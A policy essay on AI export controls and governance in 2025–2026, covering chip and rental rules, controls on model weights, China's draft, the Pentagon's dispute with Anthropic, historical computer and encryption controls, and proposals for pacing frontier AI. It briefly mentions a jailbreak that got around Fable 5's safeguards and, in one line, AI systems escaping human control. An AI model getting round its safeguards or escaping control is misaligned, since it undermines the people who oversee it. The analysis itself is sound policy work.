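Officials also created a gap themselves. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a licence to send advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the chips were going to another country. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved most of this requirement into a new worldwide rule. Four months later it said it would not enforce that rule, which left exporters unsure whether the old requirement still applied. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing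 Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, confirmed that it did. By then the gap had been open for a year, and nobody knew how many chips had gone through it, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*.

Chinese companies could also rent chips legally, because the department's old view that remote use is not an export covered rented computing power, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Wall Street Journal investigation that found large data centres in Malaysia had become a key source of Nvidia computing for China's leading AI companies.

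A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows that exception. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing to companies that are based, or have a parent, in China or another country under an American arms embargo. "Significant" means a combined score above 12 million, or about 760 H200s. BIS adds up the chips in data centres that are linked to work as one. BIS also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned buyers.

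DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million H800 chip-hours to train V3. H200s compute about as fast, so a company with 760 of them could repeat that work in about five months. The limit therefore still allows training on the scale of late 2024, but frontier models now need far more compute.

A company could also rent 700 chips at each of several unconnected sites. That would work well for answering users, but training one large model usually requires all the chips to exchange results constantly. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to respond by training at home and running their models abroad, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

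SemiAnalysis also counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule. This measures the cost to suppliers, not the effect on Chinese AI, and some of the business may return once BIS grants licences. Data centres that already exceed the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off the service.

Parekh defends the Malaysian route as a system that the American government chose, mostly for good reasons. The Bureau of Industry and Security replies in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that renting should not let anyone get around limits on shipping. That is sound if the aim is to limit how much computing China can use today. But a data centre in Malaysia can cut off a Chinese customer in a crisis, while nobody can recall an H200 from Shanghai. By allowing some sales and restricting rental, Washington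 has given up some of its future leverage.

Governments can also use controls as concessions in negotiations. In September 2025, BIS extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to their majority-owned affiliates. It then suspended that rule from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025) as part of a trade deal with China (International Trade Insights). The deal may have been worth it, but a company deciding whether to spend billions on complying, or on replacing American parts, cannot tell how long a rule that can be traded away will last.

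### Model weights, then access

The AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide rule issued in January 2025, was the first American export control on model weights. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, it covered only certain advanced closed-weight models. The threshold was 10²⁶ training operations, perhaps five times the amount used for GPT-4. Published weights were exempt, as were closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model. The rule therefore assumed that weights are worth protecting only while nobody can download an equivalent model.

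The rule also sorted countries into three tiers with different access to chips. The Trump administration complained that this damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status", according to the risk-analysis company Kharon. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that in May 2025, just before companies had to comply, Kessler told officials not to enforce the rule. BIS formally removed the control on weights only in November 2026. Since the control was never enforced, there is no evidence of how well it would have worked.

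A control on weights can preserve only the lead that closed models have over open ones, which is now a matter of months. Its supporters can reply that a few months matter a great deal in hacking. However, a licence requirement does not prevent theft, so protecting weights from a foreign intelligence service depends mostly on the developer's own security.

The government went further in June 2026, when it restricted foreign access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered even the company's foreign employees and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way to get round Fable 5's safeguards. The company had seen a demonstration of the technique being used to find a few minor, known software flaws, and it said other public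 models could find them too.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, and a technique that finds minor flaws might also find serious ones. But an export control makes little sense if foreigners can get the same help from another model. More than 30 people from industry and universities asked the government to reverse the order, citing international competition and the need to patch networks (Kelley, 2026, *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic's AI model*). Access began to return on 1 July.

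### China's draft on know-how

On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying a restricted model overseas but not access through a website, app or programming interface. In June, Washington did roughly the reverse when it restricted access but declined to enforce its rule on model weights.

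The draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

China's controls assume that its developers know valuable things that foreigners do not. This is more plausible now than when China was mainly copying American methods, because its engineers have since had to learn how to train good models with fewer and weaker chips. The controls could also make it harder for a successful company to move abroad. In January 2026, the Chinese commerce ministry announced a review of Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI agent company that had moved from China to Singapore.

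China has used this kind of control before. In August 2020, while the US government was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok, the Chinese government added recommendation algorithms to its list of restricted technologies. That gave it a say in any sale that included TikTok's algorithm. The case is good evidence that a control on know-how can block a corporate deal, but much weaker evidence that it can stop engineers from using what they remember in a new job.

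The exemptions also leave much of what foreigners want outside the controls, because Chinese companies publish many of their best models. The ministry responds that most AI technology should remain freely exportable, and that one purpose of the draft is to prevent misuse. Such a narrow control could protect unpublished training methods without discouraging foreigners from using Chinese models.

### Exporting American AI to gain influence

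The United States also tries to gain influence by selling AI. In July 2025, Trump signed an order titled *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*. Groups of companies can propose packages that combine chips, data centres, models, security and applications for a foreign buyer. If the Commerce Department approves a package, the companies behind it can get government loans, guarantees and diplomatic support.

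The programme assumes that countries building on American AI will keep relying on it, as customers of a railway builder once kept buying compatible parts. This dependence is strongest for data centres, which are expensive to replace. It is weaker for models, because a company can often switch by changing a few lines of code and repeating its tests.

Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) argue in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the AI exports programme must do more than approve deals the industry would pursue anyway. If the government supports ten data centres and companies would have built eight of them without help, the programme gains influence through two centres but takes on financial risk for all ten. A supporter could reply that public money can still change the terms of a deal, for example by adding security requirements or American models to a purchase of chips. To test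 this, officials would need to compare supported deals with similar private ones.

The US government has also given buyers reasons to hesitate. Anthropic's foreign customers lost two models overnight in June, and in November BIS imposed new licence requirements on Malaysia, Brazil and three other countries that American companies want as customers. A country that fears another sudden cut-off may keep a Chinese or open-weight alternative ready, even if it prefers American technology.

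### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic, an American company, a supply-chain risk because of a dispute over limits on the use of Claude. The government usually reserves such measures for suppliers that a foreign adversary might use for sabotage. The designation assumes that the armed forces can do without Anthropic, or at least that doing so is better than depending on it.

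Courts have reached different conclusions about the two designations. Because these rest on different laws, one can be struck down while the other remains in force. In August, a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, an appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold the other. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

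The majority's reasoning could apply to almost any AI supplier, since every developer decides how its next model will behave. The armed forces could reduce this risk by running a fixed copy of a model on their own computers and testing each update before installing it, but they would still need the developer for the next model.

The Pentagon's conduct shows how hard it is to leave a supplier. In mid-July, the Air Force told many large contractors to remove Anthropic's products from weapons and control software by 1 September. Within a month, it told them they could ignore the instruction for now. *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026) reports that senior NSA officials argued they needed Anthropic's Mythos model to find and patch flaws in the Pentagon's systems. The NSA was also testing whether the model could break into highly protected foreign networks.

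The Pentagon's technology chief said that 90 per cent of its classified AI work had moved away from Anthropic by September (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). This is good evidence that other companies can supply most of what the Pentagon uses AI for, such as summarising reports. The last tenth may be harder to move, because the Pentagon is likely to keep Anthropic longest where it has no good substitute, just as German managers saved their remaining ball bearings for essential uses.

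Private companies have controlled military capabilities before. In 2022, Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to switch on Starlink satellite internet near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. A frontier model gives its developer similar power, and governments have even less ability to build a replacement quickly. The state has power over the company too, but using it can damage a capability the state needs. That may be why the administration has struggled to agree on a policy. In September, the Pentagon reaffirmed its ban on Anthropic despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

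In October, senior Pentagon official Emil Michael threatened to use export controls and other executive powers against AI companies that do not cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*. He also ruled out Anthropic's return to the Pentagon (Stan 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). The June order had already shown how powerful this threat is.

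Elected governments arguably should have some power over companies whose products affect national security, but export controls are a poor way to provide it. If officials use them to settle domestic disputes, allies cannot tell whether a new restriction reflects a real danger, and companies have a reason to avoid military work.

### The gap between civilian and military rules

The European Union's AI Act sets safety requirements for many civilian uses of AI but does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The EU treaties leave national security to member states, and the drafters assumed that the law of armed conflict suited armies better than product-safety rules.

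The Act excludes only AI used "exclusively" for defence, though Constantin writes that it excludes defence entirely. If a company sells the same image recogniser to mountain rescuers and an army, the Act still covers it. If the company makes a separate version for the army, the Act does not cover that version until someone else, such as a police force, adopts it.

Critics object that the exclusion covers some of the most dangerous uses of AI. Governments can reply that a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions already requires them to check whether new weapons are lawful. These reviews are a real safeguard for weapons, but states conduct them themselves and seldom publish them. It is also less clear that software for summarising intelligence or ranking targets counts as a weapon.

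Export lists mostly govern what crosses a border, so they do not fill the gap. The EU bases much of its dual-use list on the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that has coordinated controls on arms and dual-use goods since 1996. Wassenaar also has a munitions list, which includes software specially designed for military use. The fact that an army could use a general AI model is not enough to put the model on either list.

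Wassenaar's members decide by consensus, and they include Russia, which has blocked many updates since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. In 2025 the EU added items such as quantum computers and chipmaking equipment to its own list without a Wassenaar agreement. Controls based on old performance measures can also miss new technology. Wassenaar's main test for powerful computers measures their speed at 64-bit arithmetic, which suits scientific simulation, whereas AI chips do most of their work with 16 bits or fewer.

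A European army can download an open-weight model, train it on its own targeting data and use it at home without coming under the EU AI Act or export control lists. Only national law, the law of armed conflict and the army's own rules apply.

### What would make each control obsolete

| Control | What it restricts | What it assumes | What would make it obsolete |
|---|---|---|---|
| US chip rules since 2022 | Advanced chips and chipmaking machines for China | China cannot soon make enough chips | Chinese factories mass-produce comparable chips |
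| H200 rule, January 2026 | Number and quality of older chips sold to China | Older chips create dependence without giving away the lead | Large numbers of older chips prove good enough, or China stops buying |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Large-scale chip rental by Chinese companies abroad | Frontier training needs many linked chips | Developers learn to train well across small, separate sites |
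| US weights rule, January 2025 (never enforced) | Exports of the best closed models' weights | Closed models are well ahead of open ones | Someone releases an equal open-weight model |
| US order on access, June 2026 (lifted) | Foreign use of two models | Answers alone can give foreigners a dangerous ability | Other available models give the same help |
| China's draft, October 2026 | Unpublished AI technology | Chinese developers know things that rivals do not | Foreign researchers discover or publish the same methods |
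| US exports programme | Nothing; it supports sales abroad | Buyers will keep relying on American AI | Switching suppliers becomes cheap |
| Designation of Anthropic | The Pentagon's use of one supplier | Other companies can replace it | One company alone can supply an essential capability |
| EU AI Act's military exclusion | Nothing; it exempts armies from civilian rules | States can supervise their own military AI | Armies adopt AI faster than their own reviewers can check it |

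## How to make rules when strategic weight may change

Every control on AI depends on a guess about what will matter when the control takes effect. In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained that such guesses go wrong because a government can still steer a technology while it is new but does not yet know what harm it will do. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote the other half of this dilemma from his book: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

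AI seems to be at both an early and a late stage of development. Each frontier model has abilities that nobody has fully tested, yet companies have already spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres for AI. In *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, Liebert and Schmidt (2010) find three assumptions behind the dilemma, about timing, knowledge and who has the power to act. The assumption about power is doubtful for AI even at an early stage, because developers in several countries are building it and no single government can direct them all.

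To keep technology controllable, Collingridge advised governments to prefer decisions with a low "control cost", meaning the cost of correcting a mistake. He also advised them to keep alternatives available and favour many small units over a few huge ones. He distrusted projects with long lead times, heavy capital spending and specialised infrastructure. Frontier data centres fit that description well.

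He also described a "hedging circle" in energy planning. Planners forecast high demand to be safe and built enough power stations to meet it. Consumers then used the extra power, which seemed to prove the forecast right. An AI race can work similarly if one state builds in case its rival does and the rival takes the construction as proof of a threat.

### A computer limit that rose almost a thousandfold

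In the 1990s the United States required a licence to export computers above a certain speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) traces most of the changes below, and the 1994 figure comes from the Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994).

| Date of change | Limit in MTOPS | What the limit covered |
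|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | Definition of a supercomputer |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | Definition of a supercomputer |
| January 1996 | 7,000 civilian, 2,000 military | Sales to countries such as China and Russia |
| July 1999 | 12,300 civilian, 6,500 military | The same countries |
| February 2000 | 20,000 civilian | The same countries |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers | The same countries |
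| January 2001 | 85,000 | The same countries |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | The same countries |

From February 1994 to January 2002, the limit doubled about every 14 months. Chip speeds doubled roughly every 18 months, which would explain a 40-fold rise in the limit over that period. Machines with more processors and a more relaxed policy after the Cold War probably account for the rest of the rise. By 2004, an ordinary new desktop ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, at least 30 times the supercomputer limit of 1992.

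Buyers could also get round the limit by linking ordinary computers into clusters. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), a report by Congress's audit office, found that people had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS this way, when the limit for a single machine was 28,000. GAO called the controls ineffective. Getting round them still took some effort, because clusters were harder to run than to build.

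The government then relied on poor evidence to loosen the rule. It justified raising the limit to 190,000 by predicting that servers that powerful would be widely available in early 2002, and it listed ten companies that would make them. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reports that officials took the prediction from the computer industry, and that by May only one of the ten companies was producing such a server. The law also required an analysis of military uses, but officials provided little.

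Experts had doubted the measure itself for years. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995) recommended basing limits on which military jobs a computer could do and whether anyone could still control its sale. Two years later Congress wrote MTOPS into law instead. President Clinton wanted to end the controls by January 2001, but in May 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing the law. The rule had become entrenched, as Collingridge had worried technologies would, and MTOPS survived until April 2006, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced it.

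The government could sometimes get a computer back or have it moved. In 1997 a Chinese military institute obtained an American computer without a licence, and the machine was returned to the United States that November. Russia installed 16 IBM computers at a nuclear weapons laboratory, then moved them to a commercial computing centre in the same town after two years of negotiations.

### Encryption rules that weakened security at home

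Nobody can recall software in this way, as American officials found when they tried to control encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the key can read it. In 1992 the NSA and the Commerce Department agreed with RSA Data Security on quick export approval for keys of up to 40 bits. A personal computer of the time could break such a message in about a month, according to *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2005). Each extra bit doubles the work of guessing the key, so a 56-bit key would have taken the same computer about 5,500 years (2¹⁶ months).

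The government relaxed its controls on encryption exports in steps. In November 1996, President Clinton's order *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* moved commercial encryption from the arms-export rules to Commerce Department control. Companies could export encryption with 56-bit keys if they promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover the keys. The government dropped this condition in 1998, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. From 14 January 2000, companies could export encryption with keys of any length to most customers after a technical review.

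Diffie and Landau consider the policy a success for its first forty years, when almost all the buyers were armies and spies. Then the internet made encryption essential to commerce, and programmers began sharing source code freely. MIT Press printed the code of PGP, an encryption program, in a typeface that scanners could read easily, and the government did not challenge the publication.

The controls also harmed Americans. Companies rarely wanted to make separate versions for home and abroad, so they often sold weak encryption to everyone. Some of it remained in use after the rule ended, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could still trick many web servers into using the weak "export-grade" keys of the 1990s.

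### The case for controlling early

The argument for acting before the evidence is complete has four premises:

1. Some AI capabilities could do enormous harm.
2. Some steps, such as publishing a model's weights, cannot be undone.
3. A delay costs less than the harm it is likely to prevent.
4. A government can enforce the delay.

In *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell defend moderate restrictions. They expect that as models improve, governments and companies will increasingly need to restrict access to some capabilities, alongside other measures. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, goes much further. It would pause advanced AI development and outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's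 AI* (2026).

Most critics dispute the fourth premise. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that nuclear controls have taken inspectors, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Those controls were enforceable to some degree because a bomb needs enriched uranium. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* objects that a treaty did not stop the spread of nuclear weapons. That is true, but President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have them by the 1970s, and today nine do. A control that does not fully stop the spread of a technology can still be worth having if it delays it.

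The third premise needs numbers that a general argument cannot supply. A ban on all advanced development would stop new medicines and better software as well as dangerous models, so the risk must be much higher to justify a ban than to justify a three-month delay to one release.

### The case for waiting

Some people would rather wait to regulate AI because it is hard to know which feature makes it dangerous. Officials need something measurable to regulate, so they base the rule on a proxy such as MTOPS, key length or the number of parameters. Engineers then find a way around it, as Nvidia did when it designed chips to fit under the 2022 export limits. Meanwhile, the agencies and companies that have adapted to the rule resist changing it. People who favor waiting therefore think governments should decide what to regulate after seeing real harms, and correct them then.

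The computer and encryption controls support every step except the last. Correcting a harm later works for a closed model, because its developer can block an abuse after the first incident. But no law can retrieve published weights from thousands of private computers. Officials in the 1990s also mostly feared gradually losing a military lead or the ability to read messages. A government can watch a gradual loss and change course, but it does not get that chance with an engineered epidemic.

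The Regulatory Review's *Focusing AI Governance on Qualitative Capability Leaps* suggests, as a compromise, that AI rules focus on new kinds of threat and leave familiar risks aside. Fewer rules would then depend on guesses. Regulators would still have to notice a leap in capability when it happened, so they would need to test models before knowing what rule to write.

### Using the time before a capability spreads

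Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, proposed a third approach in 2025. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the adaptation period before a capability spreads an "adaptation buffer". The argument for relying on it has five premises:

1. A dangerous capability appears first in a frontier model, which few can afford to build.
2. The cost of matching that model falls quickly.
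3. Keeping the capability from everyone for ever would therefore take more and more intrusive controls.
4. The frontier model shows defenders what is coming.
5. Defenders can prepare before attackers get it.

Toner separates two aims that people often confuse. A government with a "frontier target" wants to limit or watch whoever has the best models. Chip controls can help with this, because frontier training may take hundreds of thousands of chips. A government with a "fixed-capability target" wants to stop anyone from getting a model with a particular ability, such as helping a beginner attack a power grid. Chip controls can't do this in the long run, because eventually eight chips in a basement will be enough to produce such a model. Toner compares this to a world where nuclear bombs need less uranium every year. Inspectors would eventually have to watch everyone with a large plot of land,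 since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

Much of the preparation need not involve AI. Toner's rough examples include training for the companies that run power and water systems, plans for recovering from a large cyberattack, screening of DNA orders, stockpiles of protective equipment, and antivirals that work against many viruses. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) defines resilience as the capacity to adapt, and sorts such measures by whether they avoid a harmful use, defend against it, or remedy the damage. Against hackers, for example, police might arrest the gang, an engineer might patch the flaw, and a hospital might restore its records from a backup.

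*To defend against malicious AI* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) calls for defensive AI that learns what normal activity looks like and contains anything unusual before a person notices. False alarms could make this disruptive, and a hospital could not let the software disconnect a machine for every one. If a network records 10 million events a day, including 10 attacks, software that wrongly flags one normal event in a thousand will raise about 10,000 false alarms a day.

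The fifth premise is the weakest. A water company might need 18 months to replace its old controllers. If forecasters see the capability coming five months before it appears at the frontier, and open models match it seven months after that, the company would have only 12 months. The government could pay for faster work, get earlier forecasts or delay open releases by six months. Toner supports better forecasting and limited delays, so her disagreement with people who want early control is mostly about how long a delay should last.

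She also admits that the approach could fail. Several dangers might arrive together, or a new technique might suddenly make already-downloaded models much better at hacking, which would leave no adaptation period. She does not extend the argument to AI systems that escape human control, a problem people have no comparable experience with.

### When to wait before releasing a model's weights

An invented example shows what the choice between early and late action depends on. A company can publish a model's weights today. Publishing them would bring benefits worth 10 a year for five years, but with probability *p* criminals would use them to do harm worth 300. One year of testing would reveal whether the model is dangerous.

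If the company releases now, the expected value is 50 − 300*p*. If it tests first, it gives up the first year's benefits and then publishes only a safe model, so the expected value is (1 − *p*) × 40. The two are equal when *p* is about 3.8 per cent. At a risk of 1 per cent, releasing now is worth 47 and testing first is worth 39.6. At 10 per cent, releasing now is worth 20 and testing first is worth 36.

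Whether waiting is better depends heavily on the size of the harm. If the harm were 3,000 instead of 300, waiting would be better at any risk above 0.34 per cent.

A rival may also publish an equally capable model during the test year. If that model is dangerous, the harm happens whatever the company does, and the company might as well publish its own model afterwards. Testing can therefore prevent harm only if the rival doesn't publish during that year and the test detects the danger.

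| Situation | Waiting is better if the risk is above |
|---|---|
| The test is perfect and no rival releases | 3.8% |
| There is a 50% chance that a rival releases first | 7.7% |
| The test catches only half of dangerous models | 7.7% |
| Both of these problems apply | 15.4% |
| The test is perfect, no rival releases, and closed access during the test brings benefits of 7 | 1.2% |

If the rival is certain to release, the company loses 10 by waiting and gains nothing. But if people can get the same benefits from the rival's model in the meantime, the public loses nothing by the wait whenever the rival releases, and its threshold stays at 3.8 per cent. The public also gains less from the company's caution, since it changes the outcome only when the rival holds back. A company can therefore have a good commercial reason to rush even when its country has no good reason to want it to.

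If the test catches only one dangerous model in ten, waiting is better than releasing immediately only when the risk is above 38 per cent. But the company should still keep the weights of a model with a 30 per cent risk closed, because without a rival, release would do more harm than good on average at any risk above 16.7 per cent (50 ÷ 300). Poor tests are therefore a reason to publish quickly only when the risk is already low.

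Closed access helps because it provides most of the benefit without the step that nobody can undo. The 1.2 per cent in the last row is based on the optimistic assumption that the company can stop any abuse of its own service.

### Rules that can adjust

Lawmakers can build some of this flexibility into a rule. The main designs respond to different signals and fail in different ways.

| Design | What it responds to | How it can fail | How hard a mistake is to correct |
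|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Operations used in training | Better methods reach the same ability with less compute | Easy if a regulator sets the number, hard if a statute does |
| Capability threshold | Results of tests | Tests miss abilities, or companies mark their own work | Fairly easy while the model stays closed |
| Expiry date | The calendar | Legislators renew the rule without looking, or let it lapse when people still need it | Easy |
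| Reporting duty | Incidents and test findings | Companies leave things out, or nobody reads the reports | Very easy |
| Staged access | Results from the earlier stage | Favoured users gain, or someone steals the model | Easy until the weights are public |

Compute thresholds are popular because compute is easy to count. Sastry and colleagues advise governments to exempt small-scale computing and to review regularly which technologies they control. Regulators also have to decide whether to raise or lower the threshold. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of 2.5 a year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take about 6 × 10²⁴ in three years. Regulators would then need to lower a threshold meant to catch that ability, but raise one meant to pick out frontier developers as those developers' budgets grow. In the 1990s officials raised the MTOPS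 limit to keep up with the market, which spared them from licensing desktops but also let through machines they had once thought dangerous.

Capability thresholds track danger more closely than compute thresholds do. Anthropic's thresholds for biological risk and OpenAI's "Critical" level for hacking are based on what a model can do, however little compute went into it. But the companies write these frameworks and can revise them, and a company that fears losing customers has a reason to interpret its own test results leniently. Outside testers would help if they got access to the model before release.

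An expiry date forces a review only if something changes when the date passes. The Export Administration Act, then the legal basis for American dual-use controls, lapsed in 1994 and again in 2001, but presidents kept the controls in force under emergency powers. A better clause might return a threshold to a default level unless the regulator publishes current evidence for keeping it where it is.

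Reporting duties ease Collingridge's problem of early ignorance and impose little burden. California's SB 53 gives large AI developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours from 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Officials still have to read the reports. After the 1996 changes, the number of American computer export licences fell from 395 in fiscal 1995 to 42 in 1997, while exporters took on more of the screening and record-keeping. GAO's *Export Controls* found the exporters' reports incomplete. By January 2002, officials also had about 700 overdue inspections of exported computers, some for machines too old to need control.

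### The bills and pacing proposals of late 2026

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares the three major proposals on frontier AI that members of Congress had put forward by 4 December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, and none has passed.

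Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

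Requiring approval before release is the strongest protection against an irreversible mistake, but it is open to abuse if the standards are vague. The legal-affairs site Lawfare warns that an arbitrary licensing process might reward good relations with the government as much as safety. It adds that rules on release can miss serious risks from models that companies use only internally. Evaluators working inside the companies would be better placed to see those risks, although they could come to share the companies' outlook.

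Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. If recent growth continued, the tasks that AI agents can complete would become at least 16 times longer in that time. A regulator that could revise its own tests would handle this better than one bound to a list Congress wrote in 2026.

Companies can move sooner. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. It wanted time to improve security and alignment, meaning how reliably a model does what its developers intend. It has also paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, which directly limits internal use.

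The AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The effect is so small partly because competitors keep going and Anthropic's own smaller experiments continue. The delay therefore gives everyone else almost no extra time to adapt, but it could still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal.

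On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, to set the limits. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words.

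Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thinks a limit on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and developers reward success. Such training might make a model far better at hacking without making it any better at predicting ordinary text.

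Kaplan works for a competitor, but his objection is convincing because the MTOPS limit failed in the same way. It constrained one number while buyers got the computing power they wanted from clusters. Researchers could test his objection by ranking existing models on perplexity and on long practical tasks. If the two rankings differ widely, perplexity is the wrong measure. A mixture of tests would be harder to game, but also harder for companies to agree on. OpenAI's broader idea, that each increase in capability should wait for matching safeguards, does not depend on which measure companies choose.

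### Choices that hold up in more than one future

Governments do not know whether AI's strategic weight will keep growing, level off or move to another part of the supply chain. Some choices make sense in all three cases, while others make sense only if a particular one happens.

| Choice | If the weight grows | If it levels off | If it moves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace vulnerable equipment and prepare for epidemics | Limits the damage from stronger attacks | Still helps against ordinary hackers and diseases | Works whichever model attackers use | Large, continuing public and private spending |
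| Test models and require incident reports | Gives early warning | Shows which rules to drop | Shows where the danger has gone | Skilled staff, some loss of commercial secrecy |
| Test before publishing weights | Prevents some permanent mistakes | Delays some benefits | Helps only while models matter | Months of lost use, and sometimes lost customers |
| Keep several suppliers | Reduces the harm from a sudden cut-off | Keeps prices down | Makes switching easier | Paying for systems that overlap |
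| Strict limits on chip exports | Slow rivals while compute is scarce | Lose sales for little gain | Guard the wrong part | Lost income, stronger foreign chipmakers |
| Crash programme to lead in frontier AI | May preserve a lead | Wastes most of the money | May build the wrong thing | Enormous spending, alarmed rivals |

Testing is probably the best value of the six. A government body with 300 specialists at $400,000 each would cost $120 million a year, about 0.1 per cent of the price of a $100 billion data centre. The test results would also improve every other decision in the table, including whether to continue the bets.

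Replacing old equipment costs far more, and the owners often have too little reason to pay. A water company bears only part of the harm when its customers lose their supply, so without subsidies or legal duties it will spend less than the country needs. The spending would still be useful if AI stopped improving, because existing models can already find flaws in old systems.

Testing weights before publication is the hardest of the first four choices for a country to sustain alone. If it delays its companies' open models while foreign ones appear on schedule, those companies lose customers and the country gains little safety. It should therefore keep the delay short, let companies offer access without releasing the weights in the meantime, and drop the delay for any model when an equally capable one can already be downloaded.

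The two bets can still be right. A government that strongly expects compute to stay scarce has good reason to limit chip exports, even though it will regret doing so if electricity or skilled staff become the scarce resource instead. It can reduce the harm from being wrong by publishing, when it adopts the limit, what would make it change course, such as a certain level of Chinese chip production or evidence that companies can train frontier models across many small sites. Officials in the 1990s had no such test for the MTOPS limit, so they moved it whenever they came under market or industry pressure.
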